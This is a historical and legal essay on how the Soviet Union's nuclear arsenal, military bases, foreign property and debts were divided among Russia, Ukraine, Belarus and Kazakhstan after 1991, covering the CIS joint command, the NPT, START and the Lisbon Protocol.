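# How the Soviet Union's strategic assets were divided among its successor states

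## What the Soviet Union left behind and what the law said about it

The Soviet Union was a federation of fifteen republics under a central government in Moscow. When it broke up in the second half of 1991, the boundaries between the republics, which had been little more than administrative, became borders between states. Soviet military planners had paid almost no attention to those boundaries. They had put missile fields, bomber bases, weapons factories, test ranges, a space launch site and a fleet's main harbor wherever geography and the railways suited them, and many of these were outside Russia. Some assets stayed with the state where they stood, Russia rented others from their new owners, and every nuclear warhead ended up in Russia, so location explains only part of how the assets were divided.

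### From the August coup to the end of the Union

In August 1991 a group of senior military and security officials tried to remove the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and declared a state of emergency. The coup failed within days and wrecked the government they had meant to save. Power in Moscow passed from Gorbachev to Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who had led the resistance to the coup. Ukraine's parliament, the Verkhovna Rada, declared independence on 24 August. Gorbachev spent the autumn on a new union treaty that would have left defense and foreign policy to the central government, but Ukraine would not sign it. Mariana Budjeryn's *The Power of the NPT* (2016), which draws on archives in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, cites the memoirs of the last Soviet defense minister, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who recalled that both Gorbachev and Yeltsin kept telling him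 there could be no Union without Ukraine. Gorbachev meant that Ukraine had to stay, while Yeltsin meant that the Union was finished.

On 8 December the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus met at a hunting lodge in the Belavezha forest and declared that the Soviet Union no longer existed. They replaced it with the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a loose association with no sovereign powers. Eight more republics joined on 21 December at Almaty, then the capital of Kazakhstan, which left only Georgia and the three Baltic states outside. Gorbachev resigned on 25 December and handed Yeltsin his "nuclear briefcase", the portable terminal through which a Soviet leader could authorize a nuclear strike. The next day the upper house of the Soviet parliament voted to dissolve itself.

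On 31 July 1991, three weeks before the coup, Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed START, a treaty to cut both countries' long-range missiles and bombers and the warheads attributed to them. Neither country had ratified it when the Soviet Union dissolved.

Ukraine claimed Soviet assets on its territory before the Soviet Union dissolved. On the day it declared independence, the Rada also passed a resolution that placed all military formations stationed in the republic under its own authority and provided for a Ukrainian defense ministry. A law of 10 September 1991 then made enterprises, institutions and organizations under Union management in Ukraine the state property of Ukraine, although Soviet ministries still ran many of these factories. Both acts rested on the principle that whatever was in Ukraine belonged to Ukraine. Moldova and Azerbaijan took a similar position on army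 units, according to Budjeryn, while Russia, Belarus, Armenia, Kazakhstan and the other Central Asian republics wanted to keep a single army.

### What lay where

The Soviet Union had some 29,000 nuclear weapons in 1991, according to Budjeryn's *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (2022). About 10,000 were strategic warheads for the intercontinental missiles, heavy bombers and, in Russia's case, submarines that could reach the United States. Most of the others were tactical weapons for use on or near a battlefield, such as artillery shells, mines, short-range missiles and torpedoes. More than two thirds of the arsenal was in Russia, but Ukraine still hosted the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal and Kazakhstan the fourth-largest.

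| State | Intercontinental missiles | Heavy bombers | Tactical weapons | Main factories, ranges and bases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | About three quarters of the force | About half of the force | Most of the stock | All warhead production; all bases for missile submarines; the full nuclear fuel cycle |
| Ukraine | 176 (130 SS-19, 46 SS-24) with 1,240 warheads | 44, with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles | About 2,600 | Pivdenmash missile factory and Pivdenne design bureau, Dnipropetrovsk; Khartron guidance works, Kharkiv; rocket-engine plant, Pavlohrad; naval base, Sevastopol |
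| Kazakhstan | 104 SS-18 with 1,040 warheads | 40, with 370 nuclear cruise missiles | None | Semipalatinsk nuclear test site; Baikonur launch site; Sary Shagan air-defense range; nuclear fuel plant, Ust-Kamenogorsk |
| Belarus | 81 mobile SS-25 with one warhead each | None | Over 100 or over 1,000 (see below) | Mobile-missile bases at Lida and Mozyr; research reactors at Sosny; computer works for military command systems |

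Two of the figures for Belarus are uncertain. Budjeryn's dissertation lists 54 mobile missiles there, 27 at each base, and notes that the number reportedly rose to 81 in the early 1990s; her later article gives 81. The dissertation also lists more than 1,000 tactical weapons in Belarus, while the article lists more than 100. The higher figure is more plausible because Belarus lay on the expected front with NATO, but nothing below depends on it. Estimates of the number of cruise missiles in Ukraine also vary, from 588 to over 1,000.

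The pieces were less separable than a table like this suggests. Only Russia could make a warhead. Ukraine had uranium mines and the world's largest missile factory, but it could not enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium, and it had no site for testing missiles or bombs. The heavy SS-18s in Kazakhstan came from Dnipropetrovsk in Ukraine. Most of the missiles in Ukraine were SS-19s, which came from Russia, as did the bombers and their cruise missiles. A state could therefore depend on a foreign supplier to keep the missiles on its own soil working. The factory that built a Soviet missile supplied its parts and maintained it for its warranted life of seven to ten years, then took it back for dismantling.

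### Three ways of having a weapon

"Having" a nuclear weapon can mean three things. Ownership is legal title to it. Custody is physical guard over it, by the troops at the bunker and the officers who hold the keys. Launch control is the ability to order its use and have the order carried out. While the Soviet Union lasted, Moscow had all three everywhere, so nobody had much reason to distinguish them.

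After December 1991, a government in Kyiv or Almaty might claim title to a warhead that it did not guard. It might also come to guard one that it could not fire, because launch control did not depend on where the weapon stood. The order to fire started from one of three briefcases, held by the political leader, the defense minister and the chief of the general staff, and travelled through a central communications network to the missile units. Underground cables linked the missile forces to Moscow. Electronic locks on the warheads blocked anyone who lacked the codes, and other devices guarded against attempts to bypass the locks. Budjeryn concludes that nobody could simply have divided this system along the new borders, and the CIS members left it whole under what they called a joint command.

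### Russia keeps the Soviet seat

Every state that emerged from the Soviet Union was a successor state in the ordinary sense, because it took over responsibility for territory that had belonged to an earlier state. Russia also claimed to be the continuing state, the same legal person as the Soviet Union with less land. As such, it would keep Soviet memberships and treaties without applying for them. On 13 January 1992 the Russian foreign ministry sent a note asking other governments to regard Russia as the party to all treaties in force "in place of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics".

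Hardly anyone objected. The US State Department's legal adviser, Edwin Williamson, gave the American reasons in a speech that April, *Treaty Succession and Related Issues* (1992). He said that United Nations practice depended on whether a state had inherited the "legal identity" of the old member, as shown by signs such as having the historical core of the territory, most of the people, resources and armed forces, and the seat of government. Russia was the dominant part on every count, especially since Ukraine and Belarus had held their own UN seats since 1945 and so had never belonged to the "USSR" that sat in the General Assembly. India had set a precedent in 1947, when it kept its seat while Pakistan had to apply. Eleven of the republics had also asked for this outcome at Almaty. The remaining republics went through the ordinary admission procedure, in which the Security Council recommends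 and the General Assembly admits, whereas Russia merely "assumed the seat", according to a note on the CIS documents reproduced by Just Security (2022).

To decide which republics were bound by Soviet treaties, Williamson treated the events of 1991 as essentially the complete breakup of the Union, from which Russia and the others emerged side by side. If that is right, no part of the old state survived to continue it. He answered this by arguing that membership in organizations follows different rules from succession to treaties. The rules do differ, but his argument awkwardly leaves Russia a new state for some purposes and an old one for others. The arrangement held because it suited everyone with a say in it. The other permanent members of the Security Council presumably did not want to reopen the question of who sits there, and the republics were busy seeking recognition.

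The same claim applied to nuclear status. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualified were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state and promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. Williamson compared nuclear-weapon status to the Soviet place on the Security Council. He argued that the Soviet Union had held both because of its weapons, and that Russia still had them. When the three governments that administered the treaty met in February 1992, the Americans acknowledged the Russian note and hoped that the old cooperation would continue.

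Budjeryn suggests that when the other republics endorsed Russia for the Security Council in December, they also partly conceded its NPT status, perhaps without noticing. They did not do so explicitly until July 1992.

The definition excluded Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, because states that became independent in 1991 could not have exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967. Thomas Graham, the chief lawyer of the US arms control agency, argued in an April 1992 memorandum that even urging the republics to join "as non-nuclear-weapon states" was misleading, since it implied that they could choose. Budjeryn sets out a respectable counterargument. International lawyers often hold that when a state splits up, its treaties continue to bind each part. On that basis, the republics could say that they had already been part of a nuclear-weapon state, and that recognizing them as nuclear-weapon states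 would not spread weapons to any new place. The American answer was that the rule does not apply where it would defeat a treaty's purpose, and that the NPT's purpose was to stop the number of nuclear states at five. Whether the purpose was to limit states or weapons is open to argument, but the question mattered less in practice, because Washington, London and Moscow received the accession documents and would have rejected any from a state claiming to be the sixth nuclear-weapon state.

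The NPT's two classes, nuclear and non-nuclear states, had failed to fit the Soviet republics before. In 1968 the Soviet leadership kept Ukraine and Belarus out of the treaty, although both were UN members. Admitting them as nuclear states would have broken the treaty's limit on the number of such states, and admitting them as non-nuclear states would have opened their installations to international inspectors.

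Yet the treaty does not forbid a non-nuclear state to have nuclear weapons on its territory if a nuclear state controls them. The United States had insisted on this in the 1960s because it kept bombs in allied countries in Europe, and it argued that those allies remained non-nuclear as long as Americans kept control. The same reasoning permitted Russian-controlled missiles in Ukraine or Belarus.

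### The rule for state property

Continuing the Soviet Union's membership of the United Nations did not necessarily give Russia title to Soviet property elsewhere, such as a bomber parked in Ukraine. The Vienna convention of April 1983 covered succession to state property, at least on paper. Its provisions appear in the Centre for International Law's text of the *1983 Vienna Convention on Succession of States in Respect of State Property*.

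Article 8 supplies the definition. State property means the property, rights and interests that the old state owned under its own internal law on the date of succession. Two further articles distribute it. Article 17 covers a state that loses one or more parts and survives, and Article 18 a state that dissolves altogether. Both give way to any agreement that the states concerned reach among themselves. Failing one, both divide things as follows:

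- Immovable property, that is land and fixed installations, passes to the state in whose territory it stands.
- Movable property, which covers whatever can be carried off, passes to a successor if it was "connected with the activity of the predecessor State in respect of" that successor's territory.
- All other movable property goes to the successors in equitable proportions. If the old state survives, it keeps its own portion.

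Whether the Soviet Union dissolved or shrank into Russia makes little difference for property on former Soviet soil, but a large difference for property abroad. Under Article 18, which covers dissolution, embassies and other real estate outside the old borders go to all the successors in equitable proportions. Article 17, which covers a state that loses territory but survives, has no such clause, so the surviving state would presumably keep them. Russia's claim to be the continuing state was therefore worth a great deal of money in foreign real estate, apart from the Soviet veto in the UN Security Council.

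### A silo, a missile and a warhead

Silos near Pervomaisk in southern Ukraine held 86 missiles, 46 SS-24s and 40 SS-19s. Suppose a judge had to divide that base under the convention.

The silo, a hardened shaft in the ground, is a fixed installation, so it goes to Ukraine under either article. Hardly anyone wanted it, since it is of no use without the missile.

A missile is movable, and the Soviet military had laid out its bases along railway lines so that it could bring heavy missiles in and take them out. The judge must then decide whether this missile was connected with Soviet activity "in respect of" Ukraine. It seems that it was not, because the clause concerns the property's purpose rather than its location or maker, and a missile aimed at the United States served the defense of the whole Union, Tajikistan as much as Ukraine. One could argue that it was connected, since the SS-24 was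 built in Ukraine and the regiment was based there, under an army with headquarters in Vinnytsia. If the missile had no such connection, it goes into the common pool, and each successor is entitled to an equitable proportion of the pool.

The convention has no formula for deciding what is equitable. Shares could be based on population, for example, or on contribution to the cost. Ukraine accepted 16.37 percent of Soviet foreign debts and assets, as discussed below. The same share of the 29,000 nuclear weapons would have been about 4,750. The missile warheads, cruise missiles and tactical weapons on Ukrainian soil, listed in the table, added up to around 4,450. The closeness is a coincidence, as the negotiators had worked out the percentage for bank debts and embassies. Still, a Ukrainian lawyer could have argued from equity, without appealing to location, for nearly the same number of weapons.

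Warheads raise a different problem, because the convention's rule for dividing property conflicts with the NPT. A warhead is movable, like the missile, and its link to Ukraine is weaker because it came from a Russian plant, so it also belongs in the pool. The convention contains no exception for weapons. But dividing the warheads in equitable proportions would make Ukraine, Kazakhstan and even Moldova nuclear powers, which the NPT rules out. Budjeryn notes that Russia, as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, was itself obliged to prevent the others from gaining control of the weapons.

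The two can be reconciled, though this requires reading something into the text. Both articles leave open the question of "equitable compensation" between the states, so a successor might have a right to the value of its share but no right to possess it. The warheads had value because they contained highly enriched uranium, which a fuel plant can dilute for use in power reactors. Ukraine's later claim to own the warheads largely became a demand for such compensation. But the convention does not settle who pays, how much, or whether a state loses anything by giving up a weapon it could never lawfully have used.

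### Why the convention settled nothing

These rules bound none of the successor states, because the convention has never entered into force. It needs the consent of fifteen states, and only seven had consented by August 2009, when the British diplomat and lawyer Anthony Aust wrote his introductory note for the United Nations, *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in Respect of State Property*. The seven included Ukraine, Estonia and Georgia, but not Russia. Even if the convention later entered into force, it would not automatically apply to the events of 1991. Article 4 limits it to successions that occur after it enters into force, unless the states concerned declare otherwise and accept one another's declarations.

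Aust thinks the text deserved its fate. The conference adopted it by 54 votes to 11, with 11 abstentions, a weak result for a treaty meant to state general law. In his view, its drafters thought too much about colonies gaining independence and too little about federations breaking up. His main complaint is that "equitable proportions", though unobjectionable as a principle, does not tell states how to divide actual property. He points to Yugoslavia, whose successors bargained for years before reaching a settlement in 2001 that did not mention the convention. He credits that settlement to "old-fashioned horse-trading". The definition in Article 8 had even helped the side that wanted delay, because Yugoslav law had vested property in society as a whole and that side could argue that the state had owned nothing.

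This assessment may be slightly too harsh. An arbitration commission set up for the Yugoslav peace conference cited the convention as a statement of relevant principles. The Czechs and Slovaks, who wanted to agree, split their common property roughly two to one by population, in keeping with its spirit. The convention seems to be of little use unless states are already willing to share.

The American government did not treat the convention as the governing rule either. Williamson said that each part of a divided state has a valid claim to a share of the assets and responsibility for a share of the debts, and that the exact split depends on what is equitable. He would have divided even immovable property among all the republics, directly or through compensation from Russia, whereas the convention gives it to the state where it is located. He may have meant buildings abroad. He advised that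 the republics settle the division among themselves without involving Washington.

### Sixteen percent of an unknown sum

The republics tried to divide the Soviet Union's debts and foreign property through two agreements in December 1991, one on foreign debt and assets and one on property abroad. According to Alexey Uvarov's *The heavy legacy of the Soviet regime*, Russia's share of both assets and debts was 61.34 percent, Ukraine's was 16.37 percent, and the other republics shared the remaining 22 percent or so. Another agreement followed in Moscow on 6 July 1992, which the United Nations (2011) published as the *Agreement on the division of all property of the former USSR abroad*. Euromaidan Press (2014) lists the assets at stake as the money other countries owed the Soviet Union, along with banks, embassies and other real estate. The agreements did not cover factories and bases inside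 the former Soviet Union.

The scheme ran into trouble at once because no republic except Russia made much effort to pay, but the others still claimed a share of the assets. In response, Russia proposed the "zero option", under which it would take on the entire debt in return for all Soviet assets abroad. CIS leaders adopted this at Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, on 9 October 1992. The trade was attractive to most republics because they gave up only a share of some buildings and doubtful loans and got rid of a debt they could not service.

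Ukraine refused. The Independent reported from Kyiv that the country at one stage declared it would rather pay its own 16.37 percent of the 80 billion dollar debt, or some 13 billion dollars. It could not afford to, and in December 1994 its prime minister, Vitaly Masol, signed a zero-option agreement in Moscow that left Ukraine owed nothing. "Ukraine now does not owe anybody anything through Soviet debt," he said. According to *Russia Ukraine Reach Zero Option Deal* in The Moscow Times, Masol explained that the country did not have the 800 million dollars a year it needed for its share of the payments.

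The agreement needed the Rada's approval and never got it. In February 1997 the deputies put off ratification until Russia had met several conditions. They wanted a full inventory of Soviet property abroad with its book and market value, figures for the Soviet gold reserve and diamond fund, and free trade with Russia. Russia declined to provide the data. The Ukrainian objection is hard to fault, because Ukraine was to give up its share of assets in return for Russia taking on its share of the debt, and it had only Russia's word for what the assets were worth. Russia, however, kept paying the debt while Ukraine paid nothing. It repaid the Paris Club of creditor governments ahead of schedule in 2006 and cleared the last Soviet debt, to Bosnia and Herzegovina, in 2017. Vladimir Putin later put the Ukrainian part of what Russia had paid at 16 billion dollars. Uvarov calls Putin's complaint half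 true, since Russia did pay, but without the consent of Ukraine, which had not ratified the agreement and so owed Russia no assets in return.

In the meantime the buildings went mostly to whichever state could get itself registered as owner in the host country. Canada, France and Japan accepted Russia as owner early on. Austria, Denmark and Luxembourg suspended the change when Ukraine protested. Ukraine sued in London in 2001 for the building of the Russian trade mission and lost the following year, although the court also barred Russia from disposing of the building until the two states had settled their dispute. In 2007 the Danish supreme court also rejected Ukraine's claims. It relied on the Danish foreign ministry's recognition of Russia as the state that had taken over Soviet rights and obligations in such real estate, and did not weigh contributions or work out proportions. In Denmark,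 at least, the standing that Russia had claimed in its circular note of January 1992 was enough to win it the title. Ukraine did not accept the result, and in July 2022, five months into the full-scale war, its ambassador in London announced another suit.

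## The joint command, the tactical warheads and the Lisbon Protocol

The republics could argue over embassies for thirty years without danger, but someone had to command the nuclear weapons as soon as the Soviet Union ended. Between December 1991 and May 1992, the four states that had them (Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan) agreed on who would give the orders, which weapons would be moved first and who would carry out the START treaty, but not on who owned the weapons.

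### One command for four states

At Almaty on 21 December 1991, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine signed an Agreement on Joint Measures on Nuclear Weapons. According to Budjeryn's dissertation, the agreement provided that the nuclear forces would protect every member of the CIS, the four states would settle nuclear policy together, and none of them would use nuclear weapons first. As long as strategic weapons remained outside Russia, the Russian president would decide on any launch "with the approval" of the other three heads of state, by a procedure they had yet to work out. Belarus and Ukraine promised to join the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states, but Kazakhstan did not. All three agreed to send their tactical weapons to the central factories for dismantling, under joint supervision, before 1 July 1992. Kazakhstan had no tactical weapons, so the agreement did not in effect commit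 it to giving up any weapons.

The republics could not have divided the forces without rebuilding the command system. If the cables to Moscow had been cut at the border, the missile regiments in Ukraine could not have received a valid launch order, and Kyiv would have needed its own command network and codes. Building these would also have made Ukraine a new nuclear power, and the United States had told the republics it would not recognize them on those terms. James Baker, the secretary of state, set out the American position at Princeton on 12 December, in a speech that Budjeryn's article quotes at length. Washington could accept collective decisions by several republics as long as there was a single authority over the weapons, but it opposed any additional independent command. The Almaty agreement met that condition, and American recognition followed on 25 December.

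The right of approval had little practical force. Five days before the Almaty meeting, Yeltsin had told Baker that Russia would become the only nuclear power in the CIS. He said a special telephone line would connect the four leaders, but the other three "do not understand how these things work" and would be "satisfied with having telephones". Soon afterwards he reportedly signed a decree that let Russia skip the consultation in an emergency. The decree's text has never surfaced, and the report comes from Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, who described it to the French foreign minister in January 1992. Budjeryn finds it hard to imagine a decision to use nuclear weapons being made outside an emergency, since a surprise American missile attack would have left some thirty minutes for a response.

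The legal position was odd too, because an association with no sovereign powers was formally in charge of the world's largest nuclear arsenal. In the 1960s the Soviet Union had objected that a proposed Western European nuclear force under joint control would breach the NPT, and the CIS strategic forces looked rather like that proposal. In practice the joint command was Russian. Until May 1992 its headquarters doubled as Russia's defense ministry. Even the strategic troops' oath bound them to their country of citizenship and the country where they served, without mentioning the CIS. The arrangement still kept launch control in one place while the politicians argued, which was what the Americans and the Russians most wanted. It lasted until May 1993, when Russia's defense ministry formally took over.

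### What counted as strategic

The joint command kept whatever counted as strategic, so the definition affected much ordinary military property. On 30 December, in Minsk, all eleven CIS members signed an agreement that defined strategic forces very broadly. It included air defenses, reconnaissance, paratroop units and military schools as well as missiles and bombers, and it left the exact lists to be negotiated state by state. Ukraine's defense minister, Kostyantyn Morozov, complained to the Rada in April 1992 that the CIS command's interpretation covered some 400 regiments and divisions in Ukraine, along with arsenals, transport aircraft and ten military sanatoriums.

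Ukraine had already started to back out. In February it signed a CIS agreement on the status of the strategic forces but struck out the clause requiring it to help pay for them. In March it refused to sign the agreement on the CIS Joint Armed Forces, though it still took part in commanding the strategic forces, which were one branch of them.

Many Ukrainian politicians regarded the weapons mainly as a tie to Moscow. Volodymyr Vasylenko, a diplomat who helped draft Ukraine's 1990 declaration of sovereignty, thought that any nuclear force in Ukraine would remain linked to Russia's because of its technology and control systems. "By being a nuclear power we could not attain full independence," he said. According to Budjeryn, President Leonid Kravchuk followed the same logic in December 1991, when he agreed that the tactical weapons would leave by the middle of 1992 and that Ukraine would eliminate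 the strategic ones by the end of 1994. Removing the weapons quickly would also speed the departure of the last troops under Moscow's orders, which helps to explain why Ukraine agreed to such early dates and asked for nothing in return.

### The tactical warheads leave

Viktor Esin, who ran the operations directorate of the Soviet missile forces' staff, told Budjeryn in an interview that the Soviet military had begun secretly moving tactical weapons in the late 1980s. It took them out of Eastern Europe, the Baltic republics, the Caucasus and Central Asia, and put them in central storage in Russia. The Soviet republics affected did not yet have independent governments that could bargain over the weapons or object to their removal.

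The withdrawals gained a public justification in the autumn of 1991. On 27 September President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons from their sites in Europe and destroy many of them. Gorbachev announced similar steps on 5 October. The two announcements, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, were parallel pledges rather than a treaty. Removing warheads from a restive republic now fulfilled Moscow's promise to the United States, and a republic that obstructed the removal would look like an opponent of disarmament.

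By then the transfers from Ukraine were under way, and by March 1992 about 57 percent of the tactical weapons there had been removed. If Ukraine had started with some 2,600, roughly 1,100 were left. Kravchuk halted the transfers in late February, according to Budjeryn's article, and announced this on 12 March. He said he had done so because Ukraine had no guarantee that Russia was destroying the warheads it received. He told a press conference that moving weapons from one country to another did not reduce the number in the world.

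This was a fair point, since under the Almaty agreement Ukraine was giving up the weapons to be dismantled under joint supervision, not added to Russia's stock. But Budjeryn doubts that it was the only reason for the halt. Ukraine and Russia were in the middle of a dispute over who commanded the troops and ships in Ukraine, especially the Black Sea Fleet, and Moscow badly wanted the warheads back. American defense intelligence also read the move as an attempt to gain leverage over Russia and obtain Western security guarantees.

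In *Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), Polina Sinovets cites CIA reports that Kravchuk was indignant in January 1992 when Yeltsin reaffirmed Gorbachev's pledges on tactical weapons without consulting him. She also thinks, partly because of an interview he gave her in 2016, that Kravchuk was interested in a Ukrainian deterrent. Indignation is a believable motive for the halt, but interest in a deterrent seems a doubtful one, because Kravchuk had already let more than half of the weapons go and let the others follow within weeks, in return for the right to send observers.

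Sinovets is more persuasive on why the Russians were so anxious. A commander in the field could perhaps have used a tactical weapon without Moscow's codes. Yevgeny Maslin, who took charge of Russia's nuclear stocks in 1992, said that Russian nuclear forces did not all have electronic locks until 1993, so some of the weapons in Ukraine may have had none. During the halt, Russian officials warned that the weapons still in Ukraine might be destroyed where they were. Budjeryn accepts in her reply that the question of the locks remains open, but thinks it would hardly have changed Ukraine's decision, since Ukraine could neither maintain the warheads for long nor replace them. She is probably right about a permanent arsenal, but for a few weeks in the spring of 1992, the possibility that some warheads had no locks gave Ukraine a stronger bargaining position.

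On 9 April the Rada backed Kravchuk, called for international supervision of the dismantling, and for the first time demanded security guarantees as a condition of disarmament. A day or two later Kravchuk and Yeltsin settled the immediate dispute with an agreement on how the weapons would leave, which let Ukrainian observers watch the dismantling in Russia, and the transfers resumed. On 6 May, almost two months before the deadline, the Russian government announced that the last tactical weapons had left Ukraine. Kravchuk, in Washington on his first official visit, learned of it from journalists' questions at a press conference.

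Ukraine's president learned from reporters that about a thousand nuclear weapons had left the country, so he was not running the operation. Budjeryn doubts that Ukraine could have stopped the transfers, and suggests that the halt may have coincided with a pause the Russian military had already planned. But she also notes that Yeltsin would then have had little reason to negotiate or to admit observers. Ukraine probably had some power to obstruct the transfers, though not much.

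### Gone before Ukraine had asked for payment

The April agreement covered removal and inspection but set no price for the highly enriched uranium in the warheads. In October 1991 Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had proposed in *The New York Times* that the United States buy the uranium from dismantled Soviet warheads as reactor fuel. On 2 April 1992, about a week before the agreement with Yeltsin, Kravchuk met senior officials and nuclear scientists to discuss Ukraine's nuclear policy. According to Budjeryn's article, some of them argued that Ukraine should dismantle warheads on its own territory and dilute the material for its own power stations. Ukrainian officials therefore knew that the uranium was valuable, but they learned only late that summer that the United States and Russia were negotiating a purchase. By then the tactical warheads were already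 in Russia.

Ukraine claimed the tactical warheads as its property only after it had sent them to Russia. Kravchuk's national security adviser, Volodymyr Selivanov, included them in a list of Ukrainian property in November 1992, and Ukraine's negotiators repeated the claim to the Russians in January 1993. In April Yeltsin agreed to discuss compensation for the uranium in the strategic warheads, as a gesture of goodwill rather than an entitlement, but he would not discuss the tactical ones. Ukraine could withhold the strategic warheads until somebody paid for them, but it had already shipped the tactical ones and had to use other weapons as leverage. It won compensation for the tactical warheads only in the wider settlement of January 1994.

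Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who later worked on the negotiations, writes in an exchange with colleagues that Moscow had not fully coordinated the withdrawal of the tactical warheads with the Ukrainian authorities. After that experience, Kyiv made clear that it would have a say in what happened to the strategic warheads and the missiles and bombers that carried them.

### Why Russia could not carry out START alone

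START covered the strategic weapons, but the Soviet Union dissolved before either it or the United States had ratified the treaty. The Bush administration had sent START to the Senate in November 1991 as an agreement with the Soviet Union and wanted to change as little as possible. In January 1992 it sent Reginald Bartholomew, an undersecretary of state, to Moscow, Kyiv, Minsk and Almaty with a plan under which Russia alone would ratify START and the other three states would each sign an agreement with Russia on carrying it out.

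The law was of little help to Washington. The successor states might inherit Soviet treaty obligations, but START had never come into force, so Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had none to inherit under it. Bartholomew told his hosts that "legal theories" alone could not guide the matter. Budjeryn takes this as a thinly veiled admission that the theories might support more than one nuclear successor. The Americans were more flexible about conventional weapons. They thought all the new states should join the treaty limiting tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe, with the forces divided among them.

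The location of the weapons was a bigger obstacle. The three republics had 361 intercontinental missiles and 84 heavy bombers on their territory. Under START, American inspectors had to be able to visit the bases, and Russia could not admit them to a base in Ukraine or Kazakhstan. Each host state could refuse them entry and obstruct the removal of the missiles. In October 1990, before START was finished, a Pentagon lawyer had warned in a memorandum that the effect on inspections would be a principal concern if the Soviet Union broke up, whatever rules of succession applied. Budjeryn's article cites the memorandum.

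All three governments objected to the American plan. They wanted to be parties to the treaty on the same footing as Russia and to have their own parliaments vote on it. Even Belarus, which cooperated on almost every other nuclear weapons issue, would not accept exclusion. The Ukrainians were the most insistent, and some of them told Bartholomew's delegation that they had doubts about joining the NPT as a non-nuclear state.

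Russia's foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, objected in April 1992 that if Ukraine was to be nuclear-free, it was "absolutely unclear" how it could join a treaty about nuclear arsenals. Budjeryn points out that this was not quite correct. START limited missiles, bombers and launchers, and counted warheads only by attributing a number to each type of missile or bomber, so a state without warheads could in principle have missiles to cut. But everything the treaty covered belonged to the nuclear forces of a superpower, and Kozyrev had reason to worry about what else the republics might claim once they had signed as equals.

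There was also a practical danger, because START only reduced arsenals, by up to 40 percent. If four equal parties had each cut their missiles by that proportion, Ukraine would have destroyed about 70 of its 176 and kept more than 100. The Americans needed to give the republics equal standing in the treaty but not as nuclear powers. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who had sponsored the law that paid for dismantling Soviet weapons, visited the region in March and urged the administration to treat each new state as fully sovereign. In April the State Department drafted a protocol that would make all four successors parties to START.

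### The Lisbon Protocol and its letters

Ukraine opposed the draft until the last day. It wanted to carry out the START cuts first and negotiate over its remaining weapons later, in return for security guarantees and money. Baker ended the argument by losing his temper with Ukraine's foreign minister, Anatoliy Zlenko. Thomas Graham, the lawyer from the US arms control agency, recalled that this happened in a telephone call from London, and wrote that one of Baker's aides had "never heard one man speak to another in quite that way". Zlenko said it happened at the negotiating table in Lisbon, where the five foreign ministers signed the protocol on 23 May 1992.

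As the republics had asked, Article I of the Lisbon Protocol had Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine take on the Soviet obligations under START "as successor states" of the Soviet Union "in connection with the Treaty". Other articles gave them seats on the treaty's inspection commission and left them to arrange among themselves how they would meet the joint limits and admit inspectors.

Article V required Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine to join the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states "in the shortest possible time", leaving Russia as the only nuclear power among the four successors. However, the article set no date and referred to each country's constitutional practices, which gave their parliaments a role in the decision.

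The NPT still allowed Russian-controlled weapons to stay in a non-nuclear state, as American ones did in Europe. Nazarbayev hoped to take advantage of this. In May 1992 he told Bush that Kazakhstan would join the NPT as a non-nuclear state, but argued that weapons under Russian control could remain there afterwards. The Americans did not want to rely on such an arrangement in a region that might change quickly. They therefore asked the three heads of state for letters that went further than either the NPT or START, promising to eliminate all nuclear weapons on their territories within seven years, the period START allowed for its reductions.

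Kravchuk hedged the commitment in his letter. He promised to eliminate the strategic weapons with due regard for Ukraine's national security, and "within the context" of a statement that the Rada had adopted in October 1991. That statement provided for disarmament in two stages, as the Ukrainians had wanted all along. The seven-year period also replaced the end-of-1994 deadline that Ukraine had accepted in Minsk. Kozyrev pointed out that the protocol itself, without Kravchuk's letter, was fully in line with the earlier deadline.

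The protocol did not settle who owned the weapons. In a statement attached to it, Russia's foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, declared that Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine were already non-nuclear states when they signed, which would have left them with no claim. Ukraine attached a note arguing that, as a legal successor of the Soviet Union, it had a right to possess nuclear weapons and was giving that right up voluntarily, so it expected security guarantees in return. Both governments accepted Article I because its wording does not decide between these positions. Russia could emphasize "in connection with the Treaty", which confines the succession to START, while Ukraine could emphasize "successor states".

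The United States and Russia used ratification to strengthen the commitments made by Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. On 1 October 1992 the US Senate approved START by 93 votes to 6, with a resolution that gave the three republics' letters the same force as the treaty. The Russian parliament approved START on 4 November, but barred the exchange of ratification documents, which would bring the treaty into force, until all three republics had joined the NPT. This condition meant that Ukraine's parliament could block the largest nuclear arms reduction yet agreed. Kravchuk submitted the package to parliament that month, and the deputies postponed it indefinitely.

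## Belarus and Kazakhstan: missiles given up for little or no payment

Belarus and Kazakhstan had 185 intercontinental missiles between them, and both approved START while Ukraine's parliament was still delaying it. Belarus never asked for a specific payment for its 81 missiles. In the first months of 1992, Kazakhstan claimed to be a temporary nuclear state, which might have given it something to trade for payment, but it dropped the claim in May.

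### Belarus after Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor that exploded in April 1986 was in Ukraine, about ten kilometers from the border, but the wind carried most of the fallout into Belarus. It contaminated about a fifth of the country's territory and affected about a fifth of its people, according to Budjeryn. The authorities handled the disaster badly, and many of the opposition deputies who entered the Belarusian parliament in March 1990 had campaigned for its victims. Stanislau Shushkevich, later the speaker of parliament, headed the nuclear physics department at the state university when the accident happened, and the disaster led him into politics too.

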